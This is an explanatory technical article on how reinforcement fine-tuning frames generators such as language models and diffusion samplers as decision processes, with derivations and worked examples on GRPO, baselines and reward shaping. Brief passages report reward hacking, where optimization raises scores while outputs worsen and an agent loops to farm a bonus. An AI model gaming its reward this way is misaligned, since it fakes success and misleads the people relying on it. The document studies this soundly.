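# How the decision-process framing of a generator shapes what reinforcement fine-tuning optimizes

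## What does it mean to treat a generator as a decision-maker?

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples it learned from. Developers first train it to imitate those examples by adjusting its parameters until its outputs have roughly the same statistics. Imitation doesn't guarantee that an answer is right or that a picture matches its caption, so many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule called the reward grades them, and developers update the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The reward can be a check against a known answer, a person's rating, or the output of a second model trained to predict such ratings.

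RL was developed around agents that act over time, such as robots and game-playing programs, and its formulas require a definition of what the agent observes, what it can do and when an episode ends. These definitions are not obvious for a generator. When a language model writes a reply of 400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), it has acted once if the whole reply counts as the action and 400 times if each token does, although the computation is the same. The person setting up the training chooses the framing, meaning the state, action, horizon and reward timing. This choice matters because RL works by changing the probabilities of actions, and the framing determines which probabilities those are.

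### What the four main kinds of generator compute

The token decoder is the ordinary language model, which writes from left to right. At each step, the network reads the prompt and the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler then draws one token and appends it. As Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, this draw is the only random step. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is easy to compute exactly. The exact probability is harder to compute for the other three generators.

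A diffusion sampler makes an image by removing noise. It starts from $x_T$, a grid of random numbers, and takes $T$ steps to a finished image $x_0$. At each step the network estimates what a slightly cleaner version should look like, and the sampler draws the next image from a normal distribution around that estimate. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, write the step as

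$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\rho_\theta(x_t,t),\ \sigma^2(t)I\big),$$

where $\rho_\theta$ is the network's estimate and $\sigma(t)$ a preset noise level. Chance enters at the start and again at every step. The probability of a single step is a normal density and easy to evaluate. The probability of the finished image is much harder, because many paths can lead to it (a path is the full sequence of intermediate states), and one would have to add up all of them. The output distribution, meaning the probabilities of finished outputs summed over all their paths, is what a user actually meets.

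A flow model also turns noise into an image, but its network computes a velocity, which is the direction and speed in which the current sample should move. An ODE sampler follows the ordinary differential equation $dx_t/dt = v_\theta(x_t,t)$ in small steps without adding noise, so the starting noise determines the rest of the process. *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026) explains why this is a problem for RL, which needs varied attempts at the same prompt. New starting noise would still give a new image, but no single step has a probability that training could raise or lower. The usual remedy is a stochastic differential equation (SDE) sampler, which adds fresh noise at each step, along with a correction that leaves the distribution of samples at each moment unchanged. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) attributes this approach to the method Flow-GRPO.

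Masked diffusion language models write text without a fixed order. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a training process that blanks out each token independently, where the time $t$ is the proportion of blanks. Generation starts from a reply that is all blanks. At each step, the network predicts tokens for the blank positions, and the sampler keeps some of these predictions and blanks the rest again. A generation path therefore includes both the tokens the model chose and the step at which it filled each position. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) bases its method on this point. Randomness comes from sampling the tokens and, if the sampler picks positions at random, from the choice of positions as well.

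The same text can be generated in an enormous number of orders, so computing its exact probability is infeasible. Researchers instead use the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable quantity that never exceeds the true log-probability. *SPG* (2025) explains that raising this bound raises the minimum possible value of the true log-probability, but lowering it doesn't necessarily lower the true value, so the ELBO is poorly suited to making bad outputs rarer.

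### The vocabulary of decision processes

The standard formalism is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define it by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, a distribution over initial states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives a distribution over actions for each state. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and the policy is the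 rule for switching. The horizon is the number of actions in an episode, and whatever happens after it doesn't count.

In *One Framework to Rule Them All*, Cai (2025) describes a contextual bandit as the case where actions have no influence on later states. The agent sees a context, acts once and collects a reward. Applied to a generator, this is the one-step framing, in which the prompt is the state and the whole output is the single action. The multi-step framing treats generation as a Markov decision process (MDP) in which each token or denoising step is an action and the partial output is the state.

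In either framing, the aim is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$ by changing the parameters $\theta$. With a horizon of $T$ actions, the policy-gradient formula gives the direction of the change:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the action did than a baseline expectation, and it determines the size and sign of the step in that direction. In the one-step framing, the sum has one term, which contains the log-probability of the entire output.

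Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the expected update, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the action. Cai gives a short proof. For any state, the policy's probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and the baseline only multiplies that 0. A good baseline does reduce the noise in the update. If all rewards lie between 90 and 100, then without a baseline every sampled output gets a strong push upwards, which obscures the informative differences between rewards.

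Somebody still has to supply the $A_t$. Deciding how much each action contributed to the final reward is the problem of credit assignment. One approach trains a second network, a value model, to predict the reward from each state. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without one. It samples $G$ outputs for the same prompt and compares their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

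where $\bar r$ is the average of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose that one of four replies to a maths question is correct and receives a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The correct reply gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are correct, every numerator in the advantage calculation is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) describes an image version in which every denoising step of an image receives that image's advantage. This form of GRPO ranks whole outputs against each other and does not distinguish good steps from bad ones within an output.

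Sampling takes a lot of compute, so trainers usually take several updates from one batch, and after the first update the model differs from the one that produced the samples. They correct for this mismatch with the importance ratio, which is the probability of an action under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Algorithms commonly clip the ratio to a narrow band around 1 to keep any one update from changing the model too much. A multi-step framing has one ratio for each token or denoising step, while a one-step framing has a single ratio for the whole output.

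Most recipes also hold the model near its starting point. They keep a copy from before RL, the reference model, and subtract a KL penalty from the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. One reason for the penalty is that rewards are imperfect. Optimization tends to find shortcuts that raise the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes reward models for images as especially prone to this problem, with scores rising while the images get worse.

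### The framings side by side

All four generators can be framed either way, and the literature uses both framings, sometimes for the same kind of model and often without comment. *GDSD* (2026) treats the policy of a masked diffusion model as the probability of the finished text given the prompt. *SPG* describes such a model as an MDP whose state is the prompt plus a partly masked text, so "policy" means different things in the two papers. For token decoders, Lambert treats the whole completion as the action and says the horizon is usually 1, while Yang and colleagues treat each token as an action. Researchers dispute whether the token version is an MDP in more than name. Image generation also has competing formal mappings.

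Some framings fall in between. *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a common approximation that blanks the entire reply and part of the prompt, runs the network once, and sums the token log-probabilities across all positions. The training formula thus treats the reply as a set of separate token choices made in a single pass, even though the model generated it over many denoising steps.

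A framing can also treat only part of the generator as the policy. In *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026), a system called PONDER builds an image patch by patch. The network that generates the patches stays frozen, and RL trains only a small policy that picks which patches to generate next.

| Generator and framing | State | Action | Horizon | Policy | Source of randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
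| Token decoder, one-step | Prompt | Whole reply | 1 | Distribution over replies | Token draws, all inside the one action |
| Token decoder, multi-step | Prompt and tokens so far | Next token | Number of tokens in the reply | Distribution over the next token | One token draw per step |
| Diffusion sampler, one-step | Prompt | Finished image | 1 | Distribution over finished images | Starting noise and step noise, all inside the one action |
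| Diffusion sampler, multi-step | Prompt, noisy image, step number | Next, less noisy image | Number of denoising steps | Normal distribution around the network's estimate | Starting noise, then fresh noise at each step |
| Flow model, one-step | Prompt | Finished image | 1 | Distribution over finished images | Starting noise; also step noise with an SDE sampler |
| Flow model, multi-step, ODE sampler | Prompt, current sample, time | Velocity | Number of solver steps | One fixed velocity per state | Starting noise only |
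| Flow model, multi-step, SDE sampler | Prompt, current sample, time | Next sample | Number of solver steps | Normal distribution over the next sample | Starting noise, then fresh noise at each step |
| Masked diffusion language model, one-step | Prompt | Finished text | 1 | Distribution over finished texts, known only through approximations | Token draws and any position draws, all inside the one action |
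| Masked diffusion language model, tokens as separate actions | Partly masked prompt and all-blank reply | Token at one position | One pass over all positions | Separate token distribution for each position | Token draws; random masking of the prompt in training |
| Masked diffusion language model, multi-step | Prompt and partly blank text | Tokens to write and positions to fill | Number of denoising steps | Distribution over ways to fill in the text | Token draws and any position draws |
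| Masked image generator, order-only policy | Patches visible so far | Patches to fill next | Number of filling rounds | Distribution over positions | Position draws; noise in the frozen generator counts as environment |

The velocity in the ODE row follows *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025), which treats the flow as a continuous-time MDP.

### How this differs from robotics and games

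When a generator is treated as a decision-maker, its transitions are known and deterministic, and the "environment" is just the model's own partial output. Much of classical RL deals with uncertain transitions, such as when a robot pushes off with one leg and doesn't know exactly where it will land. When a token decoder picks a token, the next state is the old text with that token at the end. In the diffusion MDP of Uehara and colleagues, the transition is the identity: the action is the next, cleaner image, and that image becomes the state. A trainer can therefore return to any partial reply and continue it many times, which isn't possible with a robot in mid-fall. PONDER is a partial exception, since its policy must work with whatever the frozen network generates.

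Reward is scarcer than in most games. It usually arrives once, after the last step, with zeros before it and no discounting ($\gamma=1$). The same number is then used for every token of a long reply, or for all of the dozens to hundreds of denoising steps that *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* counts for one image. The formalism also allows rewards at earlier steps. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* writes the objective as an integral of reward over the whole path, with the usual case being the one where only the final sample is rewarded. Kaufmann and colleagues note that human-feedback methods for control tasks generally assume a reward for each step, so that a reward model can learn to distribute credit across a trajectory, which isn't directly possible when the whole reply is one action with one score.

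A generator also has a different starting point from a game-playing agent, which often begins with random moves. The generator can already imitate its training data competently, and fine-tuning could destroy much of that ability. Lambert traces the need for the KL penalty to this difference.

### Where the framings came from

The one-step framing comes from machine translation. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, trained a system that proposed one translation, received one score for it and never saw the correct answer. In a simulated move from parliamentary proceedings to news commentary, its BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) rose from 25.79 to 27.05, compared with 28.54 for a system with full access to news data. They contrasted their approach with language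 applications of RL that compute actions and rewards over a sequence of states. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, applied the method to neural networks and gained up to 5.89 BLEU points, also with simulated feedback. They called the earlier work RL on a "one-state" MDP. In the same year, Amazon and Heidelberg University ran a public competition on the problem, described in *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017).

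The multi-step view of image generation is slightly older. In *Data Generation as Sequential Decision Making*, Bachman and Precup (2015) interpreted a broad class of generative models as policies in a finite-horizon MDP, including the first diffusion model, which Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the same year. Their policies learned by imitating a guide that could see the target image, rather than from an outside reward.

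RL from human feedback came from a third source, the control of simulated agents. According to Lambert, Christiano and colleagues trained Atari players in 2017 from human choices between clips of play, a 2019 paper applied preference learning to language models, and OpenAI's InstructGPT made it a standard recipe in 2022. The method came from a field where episodes have many steps and was applied to a problem that translation researchers had been treating as a single step. Cai sees no marked algorithmic difference between the old interactive translation systems and the human-feedback training of today's language models.

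## When do two framings amount to the same training?

Cai's observation follows from a few lines of algebra. If the reward arrives only at the end of a reply, and the replies are sampled from the current model, then treating a reply as one action or as 400 gives exactly the same expected update. The algebra also shows which changes to the recipe make the two framings give different expected updates.

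### One action or many

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ the reply, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. A token decoder multiplies its token probabilities, so their logarithms add:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Take the gradient of both sides, multiply by the reward $R(x,y)$, and average over replies:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

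The left side is the policy gradient for a single action, and the right side is the policy gradient for $T$ actions with the final reward used as every advantage $A_t$. The two are equal for each sampled reply as well as on average, so a program that computes one has computed the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same sum for any agent. The probability of a robot's path also includes transition probabilities, but these don't contain $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient.

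*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that the objectives match too. When the only reward is undiscounted and comes at the end, an episode's total reward is the reply's reward, however one counts the actions.

The multi-step framing allows a different advantage for each token, which the one-step framing does not. The exact advantage of a token is the expected reward just after the model writes it, minus the expected reward just before. Replacing $R$ with these advantages changes individual updates but not their expected value. The average of $R$ over all the ways the reply could continue is the expected reward after the token. The expected reward before the token depends only on the state, so it is a baseline, and its contribution to the update averages to zero.

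### A two-token example

Suppose a model writes two tokens, each either A or B, and only the reply AB earns a reward of 1. The model writes A first with probability 0.6, and B after A with probability 0.5. The sigmoid function produces each probability from a raw number called a logit. Raising the first logit, $u$, makes A more likely as the first token, and raising the second, $v$, makes B more likely after A.

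For a choice of this kind, the gradient of the log-probability is one minus the probability if the model picked the favoured token, and minus the probability if it picked the other. The reply AB therefore has gradient $1-0.6=0.4$ on $u$ and $1-0.5=0.5$ on $v$. Its probability is $0.6\times0.5=0.3$, and every other reply has reward 0. With the whole reply as one action, the expected gradients are

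$$0.3\times0.4=0.12\ \text{on }u,\qquad 0.3\times0.5=0.15\ \text{on }v.$$

With two actions that each receive the final reward, the terms are the same and so are the totals.

We can now give each token its own advantage. The expected reward is 0.3 at the start, 0.5 once the model has written A, and 0 once it has written B. Writing A first has an advantage of 0.2, and writing B first has an advantage of −0.3. After A, the token B has an advantage of 0.5, and a second A has an advantage of −0.5. The table compares these with a whole-reply advantage, which is the reward minus the average reward of 0.3 and is the same for every token in the reply.

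| Reply | Probability | Whole-reply advantage: push on $u$, $v$ | Token advantages: push on $u$, $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.3 | 0.28, 0.35 | 0.08, 0.25 |
| AA | 0.3 | −0.12, 0.15 | 0.08, 0.25 |
| B, then either token | 0.4 | 0.18, 0 | 0.18, 0 |
| Expected push | | 0.12, 0.15 | 0.12, 0.15 |

(A third logit controls the token after B. It has no effect on the reward, and its expected push is zero in both columns.)

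The AA row shows where the columns differ. A was the right first token, but the reply failed, so the whole-reply advantage pushes the model away from starting with A. Samples of AB make up for this on average. Exact token advantages avoid the mistake and reduce the variance of the pushes, summed over the two logits, from about 0.047 to 0.017. A trainer with whole-reply advantages would therefore need roughly 2.7 times as many samples for equally steady updates. This comparison favors token advantages, because here they are given exactly, while a real trainer has to estimate them.

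A valid baseline must not depend on the sampled action, but GRPO's baseline is the group's mean reward, which includes the reply's own. Han and Hu show that this multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ replies, without changing its direction. With four replies, the expected gradient is three quarters of its proper size, and a larger learning rate compensates.

### Outputs with many possible paths

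A token decoder has only one path to each reply, but diffusion samplers and masked diffusion language models can reach the same output by many paths. For these models, the one-step framing therefore uses a different log-probability (that of the finished output) from the multi-step framing (that of the path).

The objectives still agree. Let $\tau$ be a path and $x(\tau)$ the output at its end, now leaving the prompt out of the notation. The probability of an output is the sum of the probabilities of its paths, so

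$$\sum_x p_\theta(x)R(x)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)R(x(\tau)).$$

The gradients agree as well, through a result that statisticians call Fisher's identity. Start with the gradient of $p_\theta(x)$, and replace the gradient of each path's probability by that probability times the gradient of its logarithm:

$$\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)=\sum_{\tau\to x}p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau).$$

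Dividing by $p_\theta(x)$ turns the weights into the probabilities of the paths given the output:

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\mid x\big].$$

The gradient for an output is thus the average of the gradients for the paths that could have produced it. For continuous paths such as those of a diffusion model, an integral replaces the sum. *Particle Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2025) gives that version of the proof, which requires the functions to be smooth enough to swap the order of differentiation and integration.

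Suppose an output with reward 1 can be reached by two paths. One has probability 0.2 and a log-probability gradient of 1 for some parameter. The other has probability 0.1 and a gradient of −0.5. The gradient of the output's log-probability is the average of the two, weighted by path probability, which is $\tfrac{2}{3}\times1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-0.5)=0.5$. If this gradient can be computed, training with it gives an expected update of $0.3\times0.5=0.15$ from this output. Training with the gradient of the sampled path gives the same expected update, $0.2\times1+0.1\times(-0.5)=0.15$. If all other outputs have reward 0, the variance of a single update is 0.0525 with the output's gradient and 0.2025 with the sampled path's gradient, which sometimes moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

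The general rule follows from splitting the variance into a part between outputs and a part within each output:

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(R\,\nabla\log p(\tau)\big)=\operatorname{Var}\big(R\,\nabla\log p(x)\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[R^2\operatorname{Var}(\nabla\log p(\tau)\mid x)\big].$$

Path-based estimates therefore add variance but not bias. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) proves the corresponding statement without the reward, for models that build objects such as graphs step by step. The extra term disappears when every object has a single path. In one of its experiments, the model decides whether to include each of 15 possible edges in a fixed order, so each of the 32,768 graphs has one path. In another, the model may add edges in any order, so a graph with five edges has 120 paths.

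*Marginal Policy Gradients* (Eisenach, Yang and colleagues, 2018) studies a case where both estimates are practical. A game-playing agent drew a vector from a normal distribution, but the game used only the vector's direction. The paper proves that the gradient based on the direction alone is also unbiased and has lower variance. Agents trained with it learned better in a one-against-one battle game and a navigation task. For generators with many paths to each output, usually only the path's probability is easy to compute, so training uses the path-based gradient, which is unbiased but has higher variance.

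That exactness depends on counting every random choice that the parameters influence. The random starting noise of a diffusion sampler can be left out, since its distribution is fixed. A masked diffusion model often uses its confidence to choose which positions to fill next, so those choices must be counted. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* constructs a small problem in which a gradient based on tokens alone is zero along a direction that strictly increases the expected reward. Omitting the position choices there introduces a bias that more samples won't remove.

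### Rewards for individual tokens

So far, the only reward has come at the end of the reply. This seems artificial, since some parts of a reply are better than others and a reader can usually tell before the end. In *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, He, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked whether a trainer loses anything by seeing only the total reward.

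They suppose that each token has a true reward $r_t$ that nobody can measure, and that the reward for the whole response is the sum

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t.$$

Their Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem states that a gradient estimated from the total reward alone has the same expectation as one computed from the true token rewards. The proof again relies on baselines. The total that multiplies a token's gradient includes rewards from earlier tokens, but the state fixes those rewards before the model writes the token, so their contribution averages to zero.

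For example, suppose that in the two-token model, writing A first earns a reward of 0.4, writing B after it earns 0.6, and any other token earns nothing. The reply AB still totals 1, while AA now totals 0.4. With the true token rewards, the gradient on $v$ includes only the 0.6 available for the second token, which gives $0.6\times0.25\times0.6=0.09$. With totals, AB contributes $0.3\times1\times0.5=0.15$ and AA contributes $0.3\times0.4\times(-0.5)=-0.06$. These also sum to 0.09, because the 0.4 already earned cancels out.

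The theorem requires that the samples come from the current model and that the response-level reward equal the sum of the token rewards. Assigning the whole reward to the last token always satisfies the second condition. But if a trainer adds a separate token-level reward model whose scores don't add up to the response-level reward, those scores define a different objective, and the theorem doesn't establish that the two objectives have the same gradient.

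A KL penalty is a token-level reward that fits the condition. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares the two framings, and its token version subtracts the penalty at every token and adds the reward model's score at the end. For a token decoder, the expected penalties sum to the divergence between the distributions over whole replies. He et al. note that combining such terms into a single number per response gives the same expected gradient as keeping them separate.

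"All you need" is too strong as a practical conclusion, because the theorem concerns expectations and, as the table showed, variance can differ a good deal. He and colleagues themselves conjecture that two algorithms with finer-grained advantages may beat GRPO. These are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a value model, and their own TRePO, which estimates advantages by sampling several continuations from points inside the reply. They expect a benefit only if PPO's value model starts out good enough or TRePO can sample enough continuations.

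### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Trainers may also add intermediate rewards to give earlier guidance, but these can teach the wrong behavior. One agent that earned a bonus for cycling towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus indefinitely.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a class of bonuses that can't do this. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that says how promising it looks. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns

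$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

An agent gains when it moves to a better state and loses the same amount when it moves back, so a loop earns nothing. With $\gamma=1$, the bonuses along an episode sum to $\Phi(s_{\text{end}})-\Phi(s_{\text{start}})$, because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. If the potential of every finished output is zero, the total bonus is the same for every reply to a prompt, so the best policy stays the best. The expected policy gradient doesn't change either, because the bonuses still to come from state $s$ always sum to $-\Phi(s)$, which is a baseline.

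Potential-based shaping is therefore closely related to per-token advantages. In the original two-token example, let the potential be the expected reward, which is 0.3 at the start, 0.5 after A, and 0 after B or at the end. Then writing A first earns $0.5-0.3=0.2$ and finishing with B earns $1-0.5=0.5$, the same values as the token advantages from before.

Grześ (2017) showed that in tasks that end, the potential has to be zero in the final state. Otherwise the remaining potential acts as an extra reward. If an ending worth 0 keeps a potential of 1,000 and an ending worth 100 keeps a potential of 10, an agent will prefer the worthless one. Every episode for a generator ends in a finished output, so this condition always applies. Suppose a trainer scores each half-finished image and rewards the improvement at every step. The rewards add up to the final image's score minus the score of the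 starting noise, which the policy doesn't control. This has the same optimum as rewarding the final score once, at the end. If the trainer also gives a separate final reward, the score becomes a second objective.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the decision process, only potential-based bonuses are guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Other bonuses may still preserve it in a particular case. A bonus of 0.4 for each A keeps AB ahead of AA, 1.4 to 0.8, but a bonus of 2 puts AA ahead, 4 to 3.

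### What breaks the equivalence

Most working recipes depart from these conditions somewhere. The departures fall under eight headings.

1. A biased value model. Errors are harmless in expectation if the trainer uses the model only as a baseline and keeps the real reward. They do damage when the predicted value replaces the reward. In the two-token example, a value model that predicts 0.2 after A and 0.4 after B turns the gradient on $u$ from 0.12 into −0.048, so training makes the right first token rarer. PPO usually blends predictions with real rewards, which trades some bias for less variance. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, avoided value models altogether because they found reliable ones so hard to obtain.

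2. Clipping. A limit on the ratio for each token cuts off different updates from a limit on the ratio for the whole reply.

3. Length averaging. Dividing a reply's summed gradient by its number of tokens gives each token of a short reply more weight than each token of a long one.

4. Discounting. With one action there is nothing to discount. With many, and $\gamma=0.99$, a correct answer of 10 tokens is worth 0.91 at the start and a correct answer of 100 tokens only 0.37, so the optimum shifts towards short answers. He and colleagues point out a further problem. The usual gradient formula omits the factor $\gamma^{t-1}$, and a discount then gives later tokens more weight, although the designer may have wanted to favour earlier ones. Lambert explains the common choice of $\gamma=1$ as a way of getting the algorithm to treat all the tokens as parts of one action.

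5. Step rewards that don't telescope. These change the total reward of a reply and can change which reply is best. If they depend on the path as well as on the output, no fixed reward for finished outputs can reproduce them, because the mix of paths behind each output changes during training.

6. Path-level regularizers. A penalty on changes to the path distribution can charge a model for reaching the same outputs by different routes.

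7. Approximate likelihoods. Fisher's identity applies to exact probabilities, and the gradient of a bound such as the ELBO is generally not the gradient of the true log-probability.

8. A sampler that differs from the model in training or in use. Replies often come from a slightly older model, and Zheng and colleagues add that separate software for sampling and training can assign different probabilities even with identical parameters. An importance ratio for the whole reply corrects this exactly in expectation. Ratios for single tokens correct each choice but not how often the sampler reaches the state where the model makes it, as Han and Hu explain. Suppose the two-token model has moved from probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.6, while the samples are still old. The true gradients are now 0.126 and 0.168, but token ratios give 0.105 and 0.144. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges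 from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) counts PPO and GRPO among the methods that accept this approximation, which Zheng and colleagues show is accurate to first order when the two models are close. Over a long reply, small differences can add up: if all 400 token ratios were 1.01, their product would be about 54, while the first-order estimate would be 5. A mismatch can also arise after training. If developers train with random sampling steps and release the model with deterministic ones, users get outputs from a distribution whose expected reward the training never measured.

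## Is a language model's reply one action or many?

When the only reward comes at the end of a reply, treating the reply as one action or as many gives the same expected update. The dispute is therefore about the noise and bias in estimating that update, and about whether a trainer has feedback finer than one score per reply.

### The case for one action

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that training on human preferences is naturally a one-step problem, because the reward model scores only finished replies and the transitions are deterministic. They also doubted that reducing variance, the usual reason for estimating values token by token, matters much here, because a pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each position.

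Their first test used PPO, whose value model $\hat V$ predicts the final reward from a partial reply. With no discounting, PPO usually computes a token's advantage as

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{i\ge 0}\lambda^i\big[r_{t+i}+\hat V(s_{t+i+1})-\hat V(s_{t+i})\big].$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far the trainer relies on the predictions. At $\lambda=0$, a token's credit is its own reward plus the change in predicted value right after it. At $\lambda=1$, the later predictions cancel, leaving the actual reward minus $\hat V(s_t)$. The value model is then only a baseline, so its errors cannot bias the update. Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue and got the highest reward at $\lambda=1$. The reward fell with each lower setting they tried (0.95, 0.5 and 0).

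They then compared four algorithms by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's replies to reference replies. PPO and "vanilla policy gradient" both treat tokens as actions, but the latter fixes $\lambda=1$ and drops clipping. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, treats the whole reply as one action and subtracts a running average of past rewards from its reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) also treats the reply as one action, but it samples several replies per prompt, here four, and compares each reward with the mean of the others.

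| Win rate (%) | PPO | Vanilla policy gradient | REINFORCE | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia model | 67.6 | 70.4 | 70.7 | 77.9 |
| Dialogue, Pythia model | 29.2 | 36.4 | 37.9 | 43.7 |
| Dialogue, Llama model | 32.0 | 52.3 | 55.3 | 64.1 |

The two middle columns give the cleanest comparison of framings. They differ by at most three points, as the algebra implies, because the two algorithms differ mainly in their baselines. The large gap is between PPO and everything else, which is much stronger evidence against biased value estimates than against treating tokens as actions. PPO's replies in the Llama test also averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE, so that run may have had problems that better tuning would fix.

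Current practice mostly follows the one-step view. Lambert describes RLOO's advantage as closely related to GRPO's, and GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe that GRPO's successors have changed the clipping, the importance ratios and the KL penalty but kept the shared advantage.

### The case for many actions

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) starts from an inconsistency in standard practice, where the reward model treats the reply as one action but PPO computes values token by token. The paper studies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. DPO takes pairs of replies in which a person preferred one, and trains the model to favor that reply more strongly than the reference model does. The original derivation of DPO treated each reply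 as a single action, but the paper derives the same loss from the token-level MDP.

Let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected reward, after the KL penalty, that any policy can reach from the partial reply $s$. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ then satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

The right side is the token's advantage, which is its own reward plus the change in the value $V^*$ that it brings. Two probabilities are therefore enough to compute any token's credit. When the equation is summed over a whole reply, the $V^*$ terms telescope and leave the total reward minus the prompt's value. Both replies in a pair share the prompt, so its value cancels when they are compared, which gives the DPO loss. The paper also proves that log-ratios of this form can represent any token-level reward, up to differences that change neither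 the preferences nor the best policy.

The experimental support is more limited. The first test used a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, with the salary changed from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job changed to a management position. The log-ratio was computed for every token. It stood out for the altered tokens and barely changed for the others, but this is a single illustrative case rather than a measurement. A second test searched for replies with a high total log-probability by keeping five candidates at each step, which raised win rates by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more candidates, the replies became very long and the win rates fell.

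These results show that token-level credit exists at the optimum, but not that a trainer must treat tokens as actions to get it. A distribution over whole replies determines the probability of each next token, so an optimal one-step solution contains the same credit.

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, made the stronger claim that token-level rewards let a model learn from far fewer samples. Their proof considers a vocabulary of $A$ tokens, replies of length $H$, and a strong model that scores each token by its log-probability and gives some reply a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$. A learner that sees only total scores must try all $A^H$ replies to be sure of finding the best, while one that sees token scores needs to try at most $A^{\min\{\xi+1,H\}}$. Adding a token can never raise a reply's probability, so the second learner can discard all replies that share an opening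 once that opening's probability falls below $A^{-\xi}$. With a vocabulary of two tokens, replies of length 20 and $\xi=3$, the first learner must try 1,048,576 replies and the second at most 16.

This gap arises because the second learner receives 20 numbers as feedback on each reply, while the first receives one. Calling each token an action does not add any feedback.

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) is a practical method that gets token scores from preference data. It first trains a model with DPO, then runs PPO with that model's log-ratio as a reward for each token and an ordinary reward at the end of the reply. Starting from Llama-3-8B, RTO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 27.0% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.5% for PPO. It matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data.

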